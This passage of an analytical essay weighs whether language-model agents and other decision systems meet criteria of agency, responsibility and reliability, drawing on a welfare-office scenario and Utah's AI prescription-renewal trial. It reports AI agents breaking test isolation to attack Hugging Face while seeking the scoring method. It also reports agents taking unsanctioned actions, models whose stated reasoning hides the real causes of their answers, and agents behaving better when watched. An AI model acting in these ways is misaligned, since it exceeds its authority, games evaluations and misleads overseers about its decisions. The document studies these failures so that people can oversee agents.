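| Allegheny tool | In part; accuracy is moderate, and nobody can check most individual scores | Children, if it directs help to them; parents often disagree | In part; staff catch some wrong scores | Not from the score alone; analysts can trace the first model's calculations |
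| Smart Check | No | In intention, but not in the pilot | Yes; the city stopped using it | Yes, for the calculation |
| AI-supported mammography | Yes in the Swedish trial; these results can't settle it for other countries | Yes | In part; some missed cancers appear only later | In part; a radiologist can explain what the image shows |
| IDx-DR | Yes at the clinics tested, for one disease | Yes, most clearly where specialists are scarce | False alarms, yes; missed cases, perhaps a year later | In part; a specialist can examine the eye after a referral |
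| Waymo | Yes on city streets where it operates; these data don't cover freeways or heavy snow | Yes, including people outside the car | Yes, once someone notices them | In part; engineers can study recordings, but an injured person depends on the company or a court to get them |

Smart Check's calculations were the easiest to follow of any system in the table, yet it was the least successful in use. Its openness helped the city and journalists examine it but didn't make its predictions accurate. Waymo's cars have the best safety record, but a cyclist injured by one may find it harder to get an explanation than an Amsterdam applicant assessed by Smart Check would. An organisation choosing a system therefore has to test separately whether it is reliable and whether it provides good explanations.

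## How language-model agents measure up

A language-model agent can produce fluent English answers to questions about a decision, whereas the Allegheny tool can't explain to a parent why a family scored 19, and Smart Check couldn't discuss its flags with an applicant. An agent can also plan a task and use other software to carry it out. These abilities might let agents meet criteria that narrower systems don't. They also make it possible for an agent to take actions its owner never authorised, a failure that can't occur with a tool that only returns a number.

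### Agency in a deployed agent

The welfare office's agent, which reads files, writes to claimants and suspends payments, is clearly interactive in Floridi and Sanders's sense. It is also autonomous, because one instruction to clear a backlog may lead to fifty steps that nobody specified. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes the agency of AI assistants as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions towards a user's general goal without being told each one. It adds that assistants are not obviously the kind of thing that can have intentions.

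Whether the agent is adaptive depends on how the office sets it up. Developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, so the agent doesn't revise them overnight as the triage program does. But the office may let it keep notes. If a caseworker adds "never suspend anyone who is in hospital", the model processes that sentence next time, and the agent's behaviour changes. As with Menace, whether this counts as adaptability depends on how closely an observer looks. If the office deleted the notes every night, the agent would carry nothing over to the next day.

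Unlike a triage program, an agent like this can write a sensible paragraph about whether suspending a sick woman's payments would be fair. Freire, Nahon and colleagues suggest calling such a system an "agentic tool" in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). The term means that the system pursues goals with some independence, but doesn't imply that it has intentions or bears responsibility. Critics of machine responsibility think no language model can be more than an agentic tool.

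### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be morally responsible because of how they work:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making a commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. An agent with these capacities has the kind of free will that responsibility requires.
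4. Language models have neither capacity.
5. They are therefore not fitting subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. When a woman thinks "there is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog, and it means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken. Keshet calls the woman's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived, and classifies language models' intentionality as derived.

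The title refers to how a model generates text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate procedure picks one. Suppose that after processing a claimant's file, the model gives "suspend" a probability of 60 percent, "continue" 30 percent and "refer" 10 percent. If the office runs the same file through the agent ten times, it will get about six suspensions.

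Engineers can also adjust a setting called temperature. The procedure raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which gives "suspend" 78 percent, "continue" 20 percent and "refer" 2 percent. At a temperature of 2, "suspend" falls to 47 percent. An engineer could therefore change how many people lose their payments without giving the agent any new information about them. Keshet is surely right that this kind of variation isn't choice, just as a judge who rolled a die to pick a sentence would not be exercising her freedom to judge.

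But randomness can't be the main problem, because the office could set the procedure to always pick the most probable token, and the same file would then normally produce the same decision. Keshet would still deny that the model had chosen, so the argument rests on the fourth premise and on what happens before the sampling. His account of that stage is incomplete. He describes training as learning to predict the next token in human text, and says that sampling plays no part in it. Developers also train current agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own outputs and a scoring process rewards some of them. Imitating text is therefore not the only thing that shapes the outputs, though this doesn't show that they mean anything to the model.

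### Functionalist and compatibilist replies

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a commitment because of its causal role, whatever it is made of, so a system with the right organisation could have commitments of its own. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs from the same inputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. That is a good answer to someone who looks only at behaviour, but functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. They would ask whether anything in the agent plays the causal role of a commitment. If the office's agent promises a claimant on Monday that it won't suspend her payments before Friday, does the promise constrain its planning when it is told on Wednesday to cut costs? And if it breaks the promise, does it treat that as something to explain or put right?

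Keshet has some evidence on this point. A model may say that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking them in another conversation, and it has no way to reconcile the two. People also contradict themselves, but they can usually feel embarrassed when they are told about it. An agent with reliable notes might be better at keeping an earlier promise, and the office could test whether it was. Keshet would call this a simulation of commitment, but a functionalist would ask what real commitment includes that the simulation lacks.

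Compatibilists, like Schlick, think that a fully determined action can be free. Keshet accepts this but argues that language models fail Fischer and Ravizza's test of responding to reasons, because statistical correlations govern what they do. However, we can't tell whether a process responds to reasons just from knowing that it is statistical, or that it is electrochemical, as in a brain. That depends on what it would do in other possible cases. An agent that responds to reasons would stop a suspension if it learned that the claimant's son was in intensive care, but not merely because the claimant had used a longer word for "hospital". Whether a language model responds to reasons is therefore partly an empirical question, and the answer can differ between models.

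Fischer and Ravizza also require the process to be the person's own, and Keshet's argument is stronger on this requirement. The office's agent didn't adopt its way of deciding and can't take responsibility for it. If a caseworker changes the agent's instructions, the agent has no standpoint from which to object that the new ones aren't its own.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on what happens inside a model. On this account, undertaking a commitment means having a place in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and stop taking your word. This place is a social position, so no test of a model's abilities could show that the model has it. This explains why models haven't become more accountable as they have improved. But people create social positions, as they did for companies, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future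 institutions could create one for an artificial system.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

Claimants can ask for reasons before this dispute is settled. An agent can explain each suspension in a paragraph, and a caseworker may find that paragraph more convincing than a list of weights. The explanation is useful only if it describes what produced the decision.

Researchers have tested this by influencing an answer and then checking whether the model's explanation mentions the influence. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was evidently the cause, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it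 in only 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent.

Another Anthropic team traced the calculations inside an older model as it added 36 and 59. One group of calculations estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when the researchers asked how it had done so, it described carrying the one, which is a valid method taught in school but not the method they had traced.

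Models have some access to their own workings. Fenoglio reports that models trained to behave in a particular way can often describe that tendency when asked. In another experiment, Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's calculations and checked whether the model's reports about itself reflected it. They sometimes did, but Lindsey found this ability highly unreliable and dependent on context.

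These results are less surprising given how a model produces explanations. It learns from human writing what a good explanation looks like and generates one the same way it generates any other text, so nothing guarantees that the calculations behind a decision also shape the explanation. Similarly, a manager may sincerely believe she rejected a candidate because of his experience when his accent put her off. But her colleagues don't usually treat her explanation as a technical record, and an office might well treat an agent's explanation as one. The tests also used models that have since been replaced, so the exact percentages may no longer hold. An office that relied on its agent's explanations would need results for the model it used.

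The office can also test explanations without looking inside the model. Suppose the agent suspends a man's payments and says the reason is that he has moved abroad. Lumbroso proposed changing one fact and running the decision again. Because sampling makes an agent's outputs vary, the office would have to run each version many times. If the agent suspended payments in 40 of 100 runs with the man's real name and in 22 of 100 with a different one, the name was probably affecting the decision, even if the agent's explanation didn't mention it. Records of which files the agent opened and which commands it sent are also better evidence than its own summary, because they can show, for example, that it never opened the letter with the man's new address.

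### Measuring moral competence

Rewording a question also tests what an answer depends on. Keshet cites a 2025 study in which Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder put realistic moral dilemmas to language models and to people. The models' answers favoured inaction more strongly than people's did. Most models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers turned the question round.

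This could easily happen in a welfare office. One caseworker asks whether to continue a claimant's payments, and the model answers no. Her colleague asks whether to stop them, and the model again answers no. Each would get a paragraph justifying the answer, and neither would know that the other had received the opposite advice. The contradiction counts directly against the claim that the model was responding to reasons, because the claimant's circumstances were identical.

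Consistency isn't enough either, since a model that advised against every payment would be perfectly consistent. The psychologist Bertram Malle, in his 2025 slides *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, divides trustworthiness into performance (competence and reliability) and a moral part (being ethical, transparent and benevolent). To be ethical in this sense, a system would have to represent norms that vary in strength and differ between communities and situations, and update them as people correct it. Transparency would require it to monitor and explain itself truthfully, and benevolence would require it to take other people's perspectives into account.

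Malle doesn't claim that language models have these capacities, and suggests building norms into an explicit structure that human teachers can inspect and rearrange. His list is useful because a tester can turn most of it into test cases. An agent that represents graded norms should treat a missed deadline as less serious than a forged document. If a supervisor corrects it for suspending someone in hospital, it should also hesitate to suspend someone in a hospice, but not someone who merely visited a hospital. Passing such tests would be evidence that the agent can apply norms competently, but not that it cares about anyone, which Véliz would still require.

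About 70 percent of people already think robots and AI can be blamed, according to Malle, although roughly 20 percent decline to judge whether robots are morally trustworthy. Like the bail experiments, these figures describe only how people see machines.

### Half of long tasks is not dependable success

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can handle. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March.

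Agents succeed dependably only on much shorter tasks. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, using an earlier set of tasks, it estimated a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. The 80 percent horizon is also growing quickly. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated that METR's 80 percent horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months. At that rate, 27 minutes would grow to a little over three hours within a year.

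An agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful to a programmer, because she can run its program and discard it if it doesn't work. A claimant whose payments stop can't test the decision this way. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time would still mishandle 200 of every 1,000 claims. Errors are also more likely in longer tasks. If an agent gets each of fifty steps right 99 percent of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete only about 61 percent of tasks without an error. With 99.9 percent accuracy at each step, it would complete about 95 percent. Agents sometimes find and fix their own mistakes, so the real figures may be better, but an office can't count on this.

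METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. The tasks are also mostly ones that a computer can score, so the horizons don't measure how well an agent would decide whether a letter about a sick child excuses a missed deadline, even though that decision takes only a few minutes, far less than any of these horizons.

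### Staying within authorised limits

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of how well they could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked.

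The UK AI Security Institute has also counted how often agents exceed their instructions. In 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent, agents took unsanctioned actions, 19 in total. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These tests don't measure how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary office work. Testers often choose tasks that tempt an agent to break limits, and may switch off safeguards that customers would have. An agent that drafts letters has less reason to probe a network than one whose task is to attack something. So the 8 percent rate in test runs can't be assumed to apply to welfare claims. But the tests do show that telling an agent what it may do isn't a dependable way of limiting it. And a rate far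 too low to notice in 122 runs still matters in wide use. If one task in 10,000 led to an unauthorised action, an agency that ran a million tasks a year would have about 100 such actions a year.

Test results can also be too reassuring, because an agent may behave better when the text it processes looks like a test. A more basic problem is that the boundary between a test and the real world is itself a safeguard that can fail, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face, which hadn't agreed to take part in the test.

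Manzini and colleagues argue that trust in an assistant is justified only if there is evidence that it is competent and aligned with the user's interests, and that the same goes for its developer. The July agents were highly competent, so an office shouldn't count skill at long tasks as evidence that an agent will keep to its instructions. It would do better to withhold permissions the agent doesn't need. If the payment system accepts a suspension only with a caseworker's login, an agent that misinterprets its instructions can't suspend anyone unless it gets hold of that login.

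### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Few organisations have published results from agents that make high-stakes decisions, but Utah is an exception. Under an agreement signed in October 2025, the state lets the company Doctronic use a system of several AI agents to renew prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the programme began that December and was the first known American effort to rely solely on AI for renewals. State and federal law don't technically allow this. Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

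The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the system to renewing prescriptions that a clinician has already written for any of 192 drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It excludes controlled substances, and the system can't start a treatment or change a dose. A patient proves her identity and photographs her old label. The system checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, then either renews the prescription or passes the request to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a doctor.

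Many routine renewals are lower-risk encounters, as the proposal describes them, but the list also includes apixaban, which prevents clots and can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms. Renewing either drug for someone whose health has changed could cause severe harm, and so could delaying a renewal.

Human review shrinks in three phases. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal afterwards. Then they check 5 to 10 percent each month. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a JAMA Health Forum commentary, describes safeguards like these as meaningful.

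The second phase is especially important because it is the first time the system acts alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of only 10 percent of cases, which would be a much weaker test than checking every case. If one decision in 200 were seriously wrong, a review of 1,000 decisions would include about five such errors, while a review of 100 would have only a 39 percent chance of including any.

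### What the trial has found

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The table converts the percentages reported by Fierce Healthcare into numbers per 1,000 requests, but the actual sample was small.

| System's recommendation | Requests | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Pass to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 thought this too cautious |

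A second doctor then reviewed the disputed renewals. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate, which would leave about 22 of the 720 that neither approved. This method favors the system, because the second doctor didn't review renewals the first had approved and the extra review could therefore only raise the rate of agreement.

The state's slides for its medical licensing board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, add that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other, and that disagreements generally involved mild risks. This suggests that the system's judgement is close to the reviewing doctors' when both have the same information. But the doctors worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If it failed to ask about a patient's fainting spells, both doctors could approve the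 renewal without knowing about them. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which could catch such omissions if its reviewers also consult patients' own doctors.

About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses that deliberate misuse could exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. A doctor had to authorise every renewal, so the safety record reflects the doctors' decisions as well as the system's. Even if the system had acted alone, 250 patients without a serious incident would be compatible with a true incident rate of a little over 1 percent.

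The trial was still in its first phase after seven months. *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, October 2026), a Hungarian news report, described a doctor approving each recommendation. So the best-documented attempt to let AI agents prescribe has so far tested them only as advisers.

The system may also change before it acts alone. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, given how often doctors found it too cautious. That would spare some patients a delay, but the published results describe the earlier version. Doctronic's fees could also influence the tuning. It charges $4 for a renewal, which rewards approvals, but it also sells video visits with a doctor for $39, which might reward caution.

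### Who answers for a renewal

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for running and monitoring the system and preserves the right of anyone harmed to seek compensation from the company. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance covering the AI, so it could probably pay a patient who sued successfully.

The patient may find it harder to hold a professional accountable. Each renewal can name a clinician as the prescriber, but the state has promised not to discipline that clinician for relying on the system, as long as she had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This protects the clinician from becoming a moral crumple zone, which is fair if she never saw the case, but she may then be unable to explain a prescription that carries her name. The agreement requires a log of every decision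 point, but exempts the system from a telehealth rule about giving patients their medical records. The logged questions and answers would help an investigator, but any written reasoning in the log would be weaker evidence, given the experiments on stated reasons.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a licensed doctor was reviewing every refill. That answered the concern about current safety well, but it didn't address the later phases or explain why the state hadn't consulted the board. The state kept the programme, and officials and the board have since formed a joint working group. The state's slides mention clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug from the list, while HealthDay's *AI Starts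 Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state removed two.

Utah has meanwhile gone further. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels, based on a scan of the patient's face and her medical history. A doctor reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand and those for the next 400 weekly afterwards. This time the licensing board met the company in advance and chose a doctor to oversee the reviews. Nolla's system is trusted with more than renewals, since no clinician has already chosen the treatment, but the likely harm is dry or peeling skin. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two more trials, one for refills that includes screening for suicide risk and one for exercise plans for pelvic floor disorders.

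### The criteria applied to agents

| Criterion | Language-model agents generally | Utah's renewal system |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal agency | Yes; adaptive if they keep notes or their developers retrain them | Yes, within a fixed procedure |
| Commitments of its own | No good evidence, and philosophers disagree about what would count | None; the company has made them |
| Reliable in new conditions | Not dependably on long tasks; improving quickly | Promising agreement with doctors; no published results from acting alone |
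| Keeps to authorised scope | Not dependably in tests | The drug list and other limits help; testers found weaknesses |
| Stated reasons match causes | Often not, in tests of 2025 models | Unknown; logs show what it asked |
| Moral competence | Uneven; rewording changed the advice of many models | Largely untested, because doctors handle difficult cases |
| Function serves those affected | Depends on who deploys them | Probably, if easier renewals prove safe; no robust evidence yet |
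| Errors corrected | Depends on records, permissions and staff | Yes for those doctors catch before the pharmacy; later phases will rely on checks afterwards |

Language-model agents meet the criteria for minimal agency more fully than a risk score does, but they are worse at staying within their limits, partly because they can do so much more. Utah's system looks safer than agents in general mainly because the state restricted which drugs it could handle, what actions it could take and how much it could do without review. A welfare office could similarly let an agent read files, find missing documents and draft letters, but require a caseworker to review the file before suspending anyone's benefits. Before giving the agent more authority, the office would need results from cases in which the agent decided alone and independent reviewers checked what happened to the claimants, using more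 than the agent's own summary.
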